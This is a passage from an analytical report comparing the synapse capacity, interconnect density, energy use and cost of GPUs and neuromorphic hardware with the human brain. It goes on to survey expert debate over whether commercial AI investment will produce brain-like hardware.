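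Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks computers by TEPS per watt. The top entry is a single machine that reaches 22 billion TEPS per watt on a graph with about a billion edges, small enough for one computer to hold. The brain's 18 to 640 trillion TEPS on 20 watts is 0.9 to 32 trillion per watt, or 40 to 1,400 times as much. The Japanese supercomputer TSUBAME4.0, which spread a larger graph over 128 nodes, reached 14 million per watt, about 1,600 times less than the single machine. The two machines' hardware and software differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap suggests that much of the energy goes to sending signals from one computer to another.

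Mishra concedes that a large enough cluster could overcome all three barriers, but calls the 10,000 to a million GPUs this would take impractical. That is true for a neuroscience laboratory, but AI companies that already run hundreds of thousands of GPUs could do it if they had a reason to.

### Synapses that change

The estimates so far assume fixed synapses, but synapses in a living brain strengthen and weaken with use. A common learning rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. To apply this rule, the computer has to visit each synapse twice as often, once when its sender fires and once when its receiver does, and write a new strength each time. By the accounting used earlier, this roughly doubles traffic to memory, from 12 to about 24 bytes per signal. The computer also needs a second index, arranged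 by receiver, to find all the synapses that lead into a neuron, which could double the memory needed to between 1.4 and 2.6 petabytes.

Learning also rules out regenerating synapses from a random seed, because a synapse that has changed no longer matches what the generator would produce. A seed wouldn't work for a copy of a particular person's brain either, since every connection must be stored. CerebroSim doesn't include learning because, according to Feng and colleagues, biologists don't yet know enough to specify the learning rules for a whole brain.

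Brains also grow new synapses and lose old ones. Simulating this means inserting and deleting table entries during the run, which is awkward when the entries are packed tightly and spread over thousands of GPUs. Golosio and colleagues mention recent software that does it on one GPU and leave a multi-GPU version to future work.

Nobody knows how much a computer would have to store about each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 study of whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer. The study's estimates of the storage needed ranged from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits. The lowest is about 0.6 petabytes, close to the size of the table with 4 bytes per synapse. The highest is more than a trillion times larger, and no arrangement of shared wires would make an emulation of that size practical.

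## Do brain-inspired chips close the gap?

A neuromorphic chip has circuits or messages that imitate neurons and synapses. Most neuromorphic chips store their synapses in small memories beside the circuits that use them, so they can handle a spike without fetching data from a separate memory chip. That saves energy, but built-in memory takes up much more room than separate memory chips, and the largest neuromorphic machines store far fewer synapses than a human brain has.

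### What counts as a synapse on each chip

IBM's TrueNorth chip stores each synapse as one bit. It has 4,096 cores, each with 256 neurons and a 256-by-256 grid of bits. Each row is an input line, each column is a neuron, and each bit records whether the two connect. That makes 268 million synapses, usually given as 256 million. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the chip's power at about 65 milliwatts. Each neuron can send its output to only one row of one core, so it reaches at most 256 others. A programmer has to make 12 copies of a neuron for it to reach 3,000.

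Intel's Loihi 2 stores lists of connections instead of a full grid, so it doesn't waste memory on pairs of neurons that aren't connected. Its listed capacity is 1 million neurons and 120 million synapses. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) lists Loihi 2's memory as 31 megabytes, or about two bits per synapse, so the listed capacity must depend on very short weights or some form of compression.

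*Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Chinese chip of the same name compresses its connections. If a neuron connects to all 4,096 neurons in a core, the chip stores the weights in order and leaves out the addresses. If many connections have the same weight, it stores that weight once. Image-recognition networks apply the same small filter all over a picture, so they compress enough for a core to represent a thousand or more times as many connections as it has memory entries. Compression would help much less with a brain, where each synapse has its own partner and strength.

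SpiNNaker, designed at the University of Manchester, uses small general-purpose processors that simulate neurons in software. A synapse is an entry in a table, as it is on a GPU. Each chip has 18 processors and a 128-megabyte memory die, according to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015). Its unusual router sends spikes as address events and copies each message wherever its route branches. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) compares this to the branching of an axon. SpiNNaker2 has 152 processors per chip, and *SpiNNaker2* (2024) lists 2 gigabytes of attached memory and links to six neighbouring chips.

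On an analogue chip, a synapse can have its own circuit. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 represents a neuron's state as a physical voltage, which incoming spikes change by adding current. EBRAINS's *Scaling up BrainScaleS-2* gives more than 130,000 synapses per chip. Stanford's Neurogrid also used analogue neurons, but many connections shared the same synapse circuits, which let its designers aim for billions of synapses, the figure in *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025).

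### The largest machines

The table shows maximum capacities, and some of them are well above what anyone has run.

| System | Year | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (one chip) | 2014 | 1 | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | 0.065 W |
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | 2018 | 57,600 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 32 to 44 kW |
| Hala Point (Loihi 2) | 2024 | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | up to 2.6 kW |
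| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 2025 | 35,000 | 5.3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 3,300 | 8 to 77 kW, chips only |
| Darwin Monkey (Darwin3) | 2025 | 960 | over 2 billion | 100 billion | about 50 | 2 kW |
| BrainScaleS-2, fully equipped | 2026 | 24 | 12,000 | 3 million | 250 | – |

The figures for Hala Point come from Intel, and most of those for Darwin Monkey come from Zhejiang University's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025). The next table shows the human brain's 180 to 320 trillion synapses and average fan-out of 2,100 to 3,700 divided by the corresponding figures for each machine.

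| System | Times more connections in the brain | Times more fan-out in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (one chip) | 700,000 to 1.25 million | 8 to 14 |
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | 180 to 320 | 2 to 4 |
| Hala Point | 1,400 to 2,500 | 19 to 33 |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 10 to 18 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Darwin Monkey | 1,800 to 3,200 | 42 to 74 |
| BrainScaleS-2, fully equipped | 60 to 107 million | 8 to 15 |

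The Dresden machine's apparent lead rests on a calculated capacity of 17.5 trillion synapses, which assumes 35,000 chips with 2 gigabytes of attached memory each and 4 bytes per synapse. Scholze and colleagues report that their software for spiking networks can't yet use the attached memory and keeps everything in the 19.8 megabytes on each chip. That limits the whole machine to at most 170 billion synapses, a thousandth or less of the brain's total. In July 2026 they were still developing the software to run large models on the machine.

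*Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) gives the Manchester machine's capacity as a trillion synapses, which would also fit in its memory at about 7 bytes each. But *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reports that in experiments, a 48-chip board using 27 to 37 watts simulated hundreds of thousands of neurons and only tens of millions of synapses. At that rate, all 1,200 boards would hold tens of billions of synapses. Steve Furber, the machine's designer, compares it to a mouse brain of 100 million neurons (Christopherson 2022, in *SpiNNaker*), which is a tenth of the machine's nominal capacity.

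A machine can increase its fan-out, the number of synapses per neuron, by simulating fewer neurons. At a realistic 3,000 synapses per neuron, Hala Point has room for 43 million neurons and Darwin Monkey for 33 million. Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey's neuron count approaches a macaque's, but at that fan-out the machine could hold fewer than half of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain.

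A simulation of a mouse brain on the same chips kept the neurons but dropped most of the synapses. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a wafer of 64 Darwin3 chips, which together hold 6.4 billion synapses and use about 100 watts. One chip could simulate two zebrafish brains, with a correlation of 0.90 on the paper's measure of how faithfully the model kept the animal's connectivity. For the mouse brain, spread over 32 chips, the correlation was only 0.65. Those 32 chips have space for about 43 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,000 in mouse cortex.

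Zhu and colleagues write that a machine on the scale of the human brain would take tens of thousands of chips. That is right for neurons, since 100 billion of them at 2.35 million per chip would need about 43,000 chips. But in the same paper they put the brain's synapse count at 10¹⁵, which would need ten million chips at 100 million synapses per chip. The lower estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses would still need about two to three million chips.

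At 4 bytes per synapse, two Rubin GPUs can store 144 billion synapses, more than all 1,152 chips in Hala Point combined. But Hala Point's cores can read 16 petabytes a second from their memories, about twice the bandwidth needed to simulate a very active human brain.

### More chips or denser chips?

According to Intel, its previous large machine, Pohoiki Springs, had about 100 million neurons on more than 750 first-generation Loihi chips in 2020. Hala Point has over 11 times as many neurons, with about 1.5 times as many chips and 7.5 times as many neurons on each. But the first Loihi chip already had about 130 million synapses, slightly more than Loihi 2, so the number of synapses in Intel's largest machine grew only about 1.3-fold in four years, entirely because it had more chips. The average number of synapses per neuron fell from about 1,000 to 111.

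SpiNNaker's designers did increase capacity per chip. The Dresden machine has fewer chips than the Manchester one, but each can simulate about nine times as many neurons and has 16 times as much attached memory. Much of that gain came from replacing a manufacturing process that was already old when the first chip was made. That chip had 130-nanometre features, compared with 22 for SpiNNaker2. Darwin Monkey and the Darwin wafer use the same chip, so any difference in their capacity comes only from the number of chips. Mounting chips on a wafer speeds up the links between them but does not change the number of synapses per chip.

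TrueNorth has about 0.6 million synapses per square millimetre. Loihi 2 has about 2 million if its area is 60 square millimetres, as Scholze and colleagues list, or about 4 million if it is 31, as Ma and colleagues list. Human cortex has 400 million to 1.6 billion synapses under each square millimetre of surface, at least a hundred times as many as either chip. Finer manufacturing won't close that gap soon, because the memory cells in these chips have shrunk very little in recent generations.

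Large machines have also arrived late. In early 2022, SpiNNaker2's developers expected to have a 10-million-core machine running that autumn. Three years later, TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) announced one with 5 million cores. Other buyers have started with smaller machines. One at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States simulates about 175 million neurons, and one in Texas simulates more than 393 million, according to Mitchell's *UTSA adopts SpiNNaker2 for sustainable neuromorphic computing* (2025).

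Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture modelled on the brain, possibly a neuromorphic one.

### Grids of memory devices

A grid of memory devices can fit far more synapses into the same area. One set of parallel wires crosses above another at right angles. At each crossing, a tiny device with adjustable resistance joins the two wires, so every crossing is a physical connection.

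The chip puts a voltage on each row to represent that row's input. Each device passes a current equal to the voltage times the device's conductance (the inverse of its resistance), and the currents add up on the column wire. With *N* rows, the current from column *j* is

*I*ⱼ = *V*₁*G*₁ⱼ + *V*₂*G*₂ⱼ + … + *V*ₙ*G*ₙⱼ, with *n* = *N*

This is the weighted sum of inputs that a neuron needs. The grid produces the sums for all its columns at once, without moving any weights.

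At a pitch of 100 nanometres, a square millimetre fits 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, giving 100 million crossings. At 45 nanometres, the pitch of the finer wiring on Intel's recent chips, it would fit about 490 million crossings, which is within the range for the cortex beneath the same area of surface. Even at 100 nanometres, 180 to 320 trillion crossings would fill only 1.8 to 3.2 square metres, or 25 to 45 standard wafers.

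These numbers are far better than anything a working chip can achieve, because large grids don't work well. One reason is the resistance of the wires. A copper wire 50 nanometres wide and 100 tall has a resistance of roughly 1 ohm between one crossing and the next. Suppose each device has a resistance of 100,000 ohms and every row is on. The last stretch of a column wire carries the current of all *N* devices, the stretch before it carries the current of *N* − 1, and so on. As a share of the input voltage, the loss along the column is therefore about

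*N*(*N* + 1) / 2 × 1/100,000

The loss is 5% for 100 rows and 33% for 256. For 1,000 rows the formula gives 500%, which is impossible and means the sum would be badly wrong. Devices with 100 times the resistance would reduce the loss for 1,000 rows to 5%, but the currents would be 100 times weaker and harder to measure.

Leakage is a problem when the chip changes a weight. It puts half the necessary voltage on the chosen device's row and the other half, with the opposite sign, on its column, so only that device gets the full voltage. In a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, another 1,998 devices get half. If current is proportional to voltage, together they leak about 1,000 times the current that flows through the chosen device. A transistor at each crossing can block the leaks, but it takes up space. If it increases the pitch from 100 to 250 nanometres, the number of crossings falls from 100 million to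 16 million per square millimetre.

The devices also vary. Suppose each can store one of 16 levels, from 0 to 15, and is typically off by half a level. Random errors partly cancel, so the error in a sum grows with the square root of the number of devices. The error is about 8 levels for a sum over 256 rows and about 16 for 1,024 rows, which is more than any single synapse can contribute. Training a network on the chip that will run it can compensate for fixed errors, but the devices also drift and fluctuate.

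Readout circuits can take up more room than the grid. Each column's current usually has to be converted to a number for the rest of the chip, and one converter might occupy 1,000 square micrometres. A grid of 256 by 256 crossings at a 100-nanometre pitch occupies only 655 square micrometres. If all the columns share one converter, the density falls to about 40 million crossings per square millimetre, and reading the grid takes 256 steps. With 32 converters, reading takes 8 steps, but the density falls to 2 million crossings per square millimetre, about the same as Loihi 2's. At that density, a whole brain's synapses would need 90 to 160 square metres of silicon.

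Designers therefore use many small grids. An IBM research chip from 2023 has 64 grids of 256 by 256 cells. Together they hold 4.2 million weights, each stored in four memory devices. Spikes traveling between grids still have to share wires. A grid also has a crossing for every pair of input and output, even for pairs that don't connect. If each of 10,000 neurons connects to 1,000 others, 90% of the crossings are unused.

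These grids may still be useful for particular tasks. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes a chip from Peking University that stores data and calculates in a single memory array. Its developers intend it for modelling brain structures in real time. The factor of 478 is a maximum, and the comparison was with an A100, a GPU from 2020. Speed on such a task is also weak evidence of how many connections a chip can hold.

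### Superconducting optoelectronic networks

In a superconducting optoelectronic network, a neuron fires by emitting a flash of light. Waveguides divide the flash among the neuron's targets, and each synapse has a detector that can respond to a single photon. The detector's pulse adds current to a superconducting loop by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Reaching more targets takes more photons, but the neuron doesn't have to charge a long wire to each one.

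However, these components are large. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* calculates that 8,100 neurons and 330,430 synapses would fit on a one-centimetre-square die. That is an average of 41 synapses per neuron and 3,300 synapses per square millimetre, about a thousandth of Loihi 2's density. Built this way, a whole brain's synapses would cover 54,000 to 97,000 square metres, although designers could stack the wafers.

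In 2022, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology demonstrated a synapse that responds to single photons. The design's main attraction is communication at the speed of light over long distances. However, keeping the network at about 4 degrees above absolute zero takes roughly 1,000 watts of refrigeration for every watt of heat removed.

### Energy and cost compared with GPUs

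Designers of neuromorphic chips argue that moving data uses most of the energy in conventional computers, so memory should be next to the circuits that use it. Ma and colleagues list 26 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each signal arriving at a synapse on TrueNorth and 5.5 on Darwin3. Fetching one 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 650 picojoules, based on figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, although the stacked memory in AI GPUs needs less. The brain runs on 20 watts and handles 18 to 640 trillion signals a second, which works out to between 0.03 and 1.1 picojoules per signal.

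The advantage shrinks if the machine has to store all of a brain's 180 to 320 trillion synapses. That would take 1,400 to 2,500 Hala Points, which could draw 3.7 to 6.5 megawatts in total. The H100s needed to store the synapses at 4 bytes each could draw 6 to 11 megawatts. Both ranges are upper limits, since neither machine would run at full load when simulating a brain at its natural speed. TrueNorth would use far less power, 46 to 81 kilowatts for the chips alone, but its synapses store only one bit each.

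Scholze and colleagues compared SpiNNaker2 with an A100 GPU on six layers of ordinary neural networks. The table gives SpiNNaker2's time and energy as multiples of the GPU's.

| Type of layer | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first | 9 | 0.05 |
| Fully connected, second | 39 | 0.29 |
| Matrix multiplication, first | 265 | 1.5 |
| Matrix multiplication, second | 721 | 4.1 |
| Convolution, first | 57 | 0.31 |
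| Convolution, second | 100 | 0.51 |

The GPU was faster in every test, but SpiNNaker2 used less energy on four of the six layers. SpiNNaker2's best result was on a fully connected layer with a single input, where the GPU can't reuse the weights it loads. The GPU can reuse them in matrix multiplication, and there SpiNNaker2 spent most of its time moving data to and from its attached memory. So a chip designed around local memory loses its advantage when the data doesn't fit in that memory.

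SpiNNaker2 does best with networks designed for it. On a small language model whose units send a message only when their values pass a threshold, it used 65 millijoules per output, 18 times less than the 1.19 joules an A100 GPU used, but took 8 times as long. Sandia Lab News' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* describes the chips simply as 18 times more efficient than GPUs, which is true of this test but not of the six layers above. In another test, training a spiking network on SpiNNaker2 took 31% as much energy per step as on an RTX 4070, a GPU for home computers.

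Intel reports up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt for Hala Point, about five times the H100's nominal 2.8. But the test network suited the machine unusually well. Intel had removed nine out of ten connections, only 10% of the neurons were active at a time, and the input was random noise, so the chips could skip much more work than they could with an ordinary network.

The usual reply to the energy argument is that GPUs do more work per dollar. An H100 has typically cost $25,000 to $30,000. Running one at 700 watts for a year takes about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $500 of electricity at 8 cents each. Even a chip that used no power would save only about $2,000 over four years, less than a tenth of the GPU's price. Matching an A100 on matrix multiplication would take hundreds of SpiNNaker2 chips, though each should be much cheaper than a GPU because it is small and uses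 an older process. Hala Point is a research prototype, so it has no market price to compare. At sites that can't get more power, saving energy is worth more than the reduction in the electricity bill.

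## Why do experts disagree about whether commercial money will close the gap?

Companies buy parallel hardware to draw game graphics and run AI models, not to match the brain. Optimists expect this spending to produce brain-like interconnection density anyway, because AI companies already pay for fast links between chips and chip makers see room for many more. Sceptics expect buyers to keep paying mainly for cheap arithmetic, and expect physical limits and rising costs to halt progress early. A third group thinks brain-like hardware is a separate product that needs public money or very patient investors.

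### How much money there is

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft report spending a total of roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, estimates the cost of one large site from a 450-megawatt data centre on which Microsoft spent $3.3 billion. He scales this up to $7.7 billion per gigawatt, then to $10 billion to allow for higher memory prices. The $10 billion figure looks too low for a site with its GPUs installed. A gigawatt can run about 400,000 Rubin GPUs, which alone would cost $10 to 12 billion even at the H100's price of $25,000 to $30,000 each.

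Much of the money pays for storing and moving data. The chip analyst Dylan Patel predicts that about 30% of large technology companies' capital spending in 2026 will go on memory chips, according to Longport, an investment news service. That share of the four companies' 2025 total would be about $120 billion.

Public funding for brain-like computing is far smaller. Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains* describes the neuroscientist Henry Markram's bid for 1 billion euros (about $1.4 billion) of European funding over ten years. The resulting Human Brain Project started in 2013, and neuromorphic hardware was only one part of it. Even the full sum would average about $140 million a year, or 1/3,000 of what those four companies spent in 2025.

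| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2025 | about $400 billion |
| 660,000 GPUs that SpaceXAI planned to add by the end of 2026, at H100 prices | $17 to 20 billion |
| Micron's plant for packaging stacked memory, Singapore | $7 billion |
| SK hynix's advanced packaging plant, Indiana | $3.9 billion |
| Human Brain Project, amount sought for ten years | €1 billion |
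| Hybrid-bonding sales of one equipment maker, Besi, forecast for 2026 | €476 million |

Besi's yearly sales of chip-bonding machines equal nearly half the funding that Europe's largest brain project sought for ten years of work. Tom's Hardware reports the Besi figure and the two memory plants.

### The optimistic case

Gamers paid for the early development of GPUs, and some neuroscientists soon saw a use for them. In 2010 Terrence Sejnowski argued in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (Scientific American) that devices based on the brain's principles were becoming plausible, because processing power, memory and communications bandwidth were all growing exponentially, even though clock speeds had levelled off. GPUs had made desktop computers as fast as the supercomputers of ten years earlier. Sejnowski doubted that anyone needed an artificial human brain, but thought the technology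 would be useful in radio networks, power grids and cars.

AI has since given companies a direct reason to pay for links. A language model runs well only if its weights fit in the memory of a group of chips that can exchange data at full speed. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online forum post, explains that NVIDIA's racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs make it easy to run mixture-of-experts models with many trillions of weights. Models with tens of trillions need larger groups, such as Google's, and NVIDIA may not ship enough of its own until 2028 or 2029. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough for 20 trillion weights at one byte each, or a fifteenth to a ninth as many as the brain has synapses. A company that wants to sell a bigger model has to buy more linked memory, so commercial demand increases both the number of connections and the traffic.

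Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) likewise credits AI demand with driving advances in memory and in high-bandwidth links, including optical ones.

Mark Liu and Philip Wong, then TSMC's chairman and chief scientist, made the chip makers' version of the argument in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* (2024). PC Gamer quotes their forecast that a GPU made of several dies would have more than a trillion transistors within a decade. They also saw "no reason why the interconnect density can't grow by an order of magnitude" or more, because the industry had already shrunk the spacing of vertical links quickly.

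Both men worked for a company that sells this kind of stacking, though their claim is modest. TSMC's pads were 9 micrometres apart at the time, or about 12,000 per square millimetre. Ten times as many would only just match the lowest estimate for the fibres in human white matter. Matching mouse grey matter would take about 160 times as many, so the "or more" in the claim would have to mean a further 16-fold increase. TSMC's published plans reach four times the 2023 density by 2029.

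Buyers who care enough can change what chip makers build. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* calls chip size a market issue rather than a fundamental technical limit. The main processor in a 2020 iPhone covers 88 square millimetres, an A100 covers 826 and a Cerebras wafer covers 46,225. Optimists expect demand to increase the number of links in the same way.

### The sceptical case

In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers wrote that to get funding, designers generally had to show that a new supercomputer would rank well. The main ranking of the fastest machines uses LINPACK, a benchmark of arithmetic on large, regular tables of numbers, so designers bought chips that could do a lot of arithmetic and gave less attention to the network. China's Tianhe-2 led the ranking but ran at about a third of its capacity, because its electricity was expensive and its unusual hardware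 needed new software. Deep learning needs so much communication that some highly ranked designs would have run it more slowly than a desktop computer.

Governments paid for most of those machines, so public buyers can favour arithmetic over links just as companies do.

Dettmers also estimated that the brain does about 10²¹ operations a second, nearly two million times what the fastest computer of 2013 achieved in practical use. That seemed to put a brain-like machine out of reach this century. The estimate assumes only 10 trillion synapses, at most an eighteenth of today's central estimate. The operation count is still so high because Dettmers treats each neuron as a small network, with a lot of calculation in its dendrites. If Dettmers is right about the dendrites, a brain-like machine needs far more arithmetic, but not more links between neurons.

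The latest version of the argument is about physics and cost. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, points out that useful computing has to bring distant pieces of data together. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but do far less for the movement of data. A chip with enormous arithmetic capacity would be easy to make and useless, because no memory could keep it supplied. In Dettmers's words, "GPUs maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as tensor cores, stacked memory and shorter numbers. Better links within a rack still help, but Dettmers expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. (Dettmers later disclosed that an AI model had written over 95% of the essay's text, working from dictation.)

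Some of these claims are correct. Dettmers says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay on a wire without amplifiers, but adding them makes the delay proportional to the distance. Stacked memory did get more expensive per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* also finds that, on some measures, the doubling of transistors per dollar about every two years has already stalled.

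The claim that GPUs have stopped improving is much weaker for bandwidth. Since the V100 of 2017, memory bandwidth per GPU has grown 24-fold and link bandwidth 12-fold. Rubin, which came out after the essay, has nearly three times Blackwell's memory bandwidth and twice its link bandwidth. Dettmers was writing about performance per dollar, so price matters too. But Rubin would offer less link bandwidth per dollar than a $25,000 H100 only if it cost more than $100,000, and less memory bandwidth per dollar only if it cost well over $150,000. It probably costs much less than $100,000.

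Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, answered Dettmers with a different argument. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu thinks programmers greatly underuse current chips, and that designing software and hardware together could yield the next tenfold gain. The two debated this in January 2026 on FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling*.

Fu's reply supports optimism about AI but not about denser links, because if better software can get ten times as much out of existing chips, buyers have less reason to pay for new wiring. Dettmers says large companies now have an advantage because a big model runs cheaply only on many linked GPUs with many users, but he expects better software to let small operators run models of about 300 billion weights just as efficiently. If that happened, some of the demand for large groups of linked GPUs would disappear, even while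 AI kept improving.

### What experts told IEEE Spectrum

In June 2017, IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked ten technologists and thinkers when computers would be as capable as the brain. Their answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years", as Crowder (2017) noted in a summary for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Most are about intelligence, but several touch on hardware or on who would want it.

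Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, was the most confident about hardware. "Every five years computing is getting roughly 10 times cheaper," he said, a trend he traced back 75 years to Konrad Zuse's first programmable computer. He expected cheap devices to have a brain's raw computing power soon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said the brain still compared well with machines, because the cortex performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts. But he also said that "it shouldn't take too long to reach rough equivalence". Ray Kurzweil, who gave the 2029 date, mentioned miniaturisation as another exponential trend, but he was arguing that computers would eventually go inside our bodies.

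Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, came closest to raising physical density. He listed the brain's "incredible form factor and energy efficiency", along with human traits such as empathy, among the things machines might not match for a long time.

The economist Robin Hanson gave the clearest commercial motive, which is that computers as capable as brains would cost less and so would replace people in almost every job. But he expected such computers to take up to a century if researchers manage to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if they don't, so he evidently didn't think a huge reward would make them arrive quickly. Martine Rothblatt also brought up the market, but only to argue that customers would select for friendly machines.

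Others thought the problem lay outside hardware. The psychologist Gary Marcus said that computers were already far ahead in arithmetic and memory, but that reading and common sense needed more powerful techniques. Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, instead considered when machines would be as intelligent and conscious as humans, and put that well over a century away. He expected a market sooner, with robotic devices in most baby boomers' homes within 20 years. *Realising Turing's Dream* (Furber, 2017) credits Carver Mead with the founding work on neuromorphic hardware, but Mead spoke only about technology's good record in improving lives.

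The experts who discussed hardware measured it in operations, not connections, and they disagreed widely about how many operations the brain needs. Schmidhuber's upper limit for 10 billion brains works out to 10²⁰ operations a second per brain. Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ for the whole brain is 100,000 times Bostrom's lowest figure for the cortex. At Schmidhuber's rate of progress, hardware would take 25 years to cover that difference alone.

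Schmidhuber's trend is also little help in predicting link bandwidth, because it tracks the price of arithmetic. A tenfold fall in that price every five years means a hundredfold gain per dollar in a decade. Link bandwidth per GPU grew 22-fold between 2016 and 2026, and because GPUs became more expensive, bandwidth per dollar grew less than that. Someone who extrapolates arithmetic will therefore expect a brain-like machine earlier than someone who extrapolates links.

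### The hardware lottery

Today's AI models seem to do well without brain-like wiring, which sceptics can take as a sign that buyers will never need it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* gives a reason to doubt this. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software researchers already have, not because it is better than its rivals.

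Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Dettmers noted in a 2015 post that sound ideas from the 1990s were impractical until researchers had GPUs. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, depended on one of the first programs to run such a network across several GPUs. In Edge's *Communal Intelligence*, the physicist Seth Lloyd passes on a similar explanation from Brooks, that while ordinary chips kept getting better, "anything that wasn't a von Neumann architecture just wasn't worth" doing. In a von Neumann architecture, the processor fetches both its instructions and its data from a separate memory. A rival design that took five years to build would have had to compete with ordinary chips that had improved several times over by then.

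The same thing could now be happening to brain-like connections. Researchers choose models that multiply large tables of numbers because GPUs do that fast, and NVIDIA then adds more circuits for it. Networks whose units each connect to thousands of scattered others run slowly on those chips, so few researchers study them, and few customers therefore ask for chips that suit them.

Dettmers reads the evidence differently. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, calculates on local data and gathers information from further away, and Dettmers thinks it does both in about the simplest way that physics allows. If so, GPUs and transformers won on merit. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because nearly every comparison between models runs on GPUs. A fairer comparison would use the number of connections and signals each model needs to reach a given level of skill, instead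 of its running time.

Companies can escape the lottery when enough of them want something new. Furber recalls that phone makers wanted deep networks in handsets, car makers wanted them for driver assistance, and some companies wanted them in toys and surveillance systems. This well-funded demand drove a search for low-power chips. But these companies wanted to run ordinary deep networks, and neuromorphic hardware had developed largely separately from those. GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a survey of expert expectations, suggests that the two could converge. It predicts that hardware suited to spiking networks will reach commercial scale within five years, largely because companies want deep learning to use less energy.

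### Public and patient money

Steve Potter of Georgia Tech, who has connected living rat neurons to robots, told AI Impacts (2015) that funding agencies would have to change their priorities before researchers could put more effort into neuroscience-inspired AI. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health paid only for health research, while the National Science Foundation might consider the work too applied. He thought only about 20 of the 30,000 people at the main neuroscience conference wanted to build human-level AI. Potter was talking about the whole field rather than chips specifically, but neuromorphic hardware relied on the same agencies. IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Can We Copy the Brain* (2017) describes neuromorphic hardware as a sprawling enterprise that government research programmes in the United States and Europe had helped to drive.

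Patient funding supported two versions of SpiNNaker but didn't guarantee money for the next chip. According to Christopherson, Steve Furber spent five years thinking about the idea for the machine before applying for money around 2005. He wanted it to send one tiny message to a very large number of destinations, which no commercial customer was asking for. The European Union's Human Brain Project later supported the second version, and in 2021 its developers founded a company, SpiNNcloud, to sell it. Christian Mayr, who leads the work in Dresden, expected the first large commercial orders by the end of 2022 and said the next chip might use a 5-nanometre process, "if we can finance it".

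That condition explains much of why neuromorphic chips are less dense. SpiNNaker2 uses a 22-nanometre process, while AI companies can afford the newest ones. SPIE's *The rise of brain-like computers and the role of photonics* put SpiNNcloud's product at more than 69,000 chips when it launched in 2024, about twice as many as the machine later built in Dresden.

Neuromorphic researchers have started to aim at commercial buyers. The University of Pittsburgh (2025) reports that they collaborated on a plan for larger systems, and cites the energy needs of AI data centres as a reason to build them.

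Brain-like hardware may have a better market outside data centres, though. In *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) sees more promise for it in machines that act and learn in the physical world. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a language model on an older NVIDIA GPU can process a word with about as much energy as a human brain, or less. GPUs manage this partly by spreading the energy used to read each weight over many users. A robot responds only to its own surroundings, so it can't spread the energy in this way.

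Olin-Ammentorp also puts the brain's efficiency at about 20 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. The paper says this assumes 500 billion synapses, but the calculation only works with 500 trillion. With 180 to 320 trillion synapses, the efficiency falls to between 6 and 11 trillion, compared with a nominal 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt for an H100. The comparison is loose, because delivering a signal to a scattered target usually takes more energy than multiplying two numbers already in place. Still, on this measure, a chip as efficient as the brain would not beat commercial chips by enough to win many data-centre customers.

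### Why memory makers kept solder

The stacked memory beside AI chips looked like the ideal market for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder, because AI companies badly needed more bandwidth.

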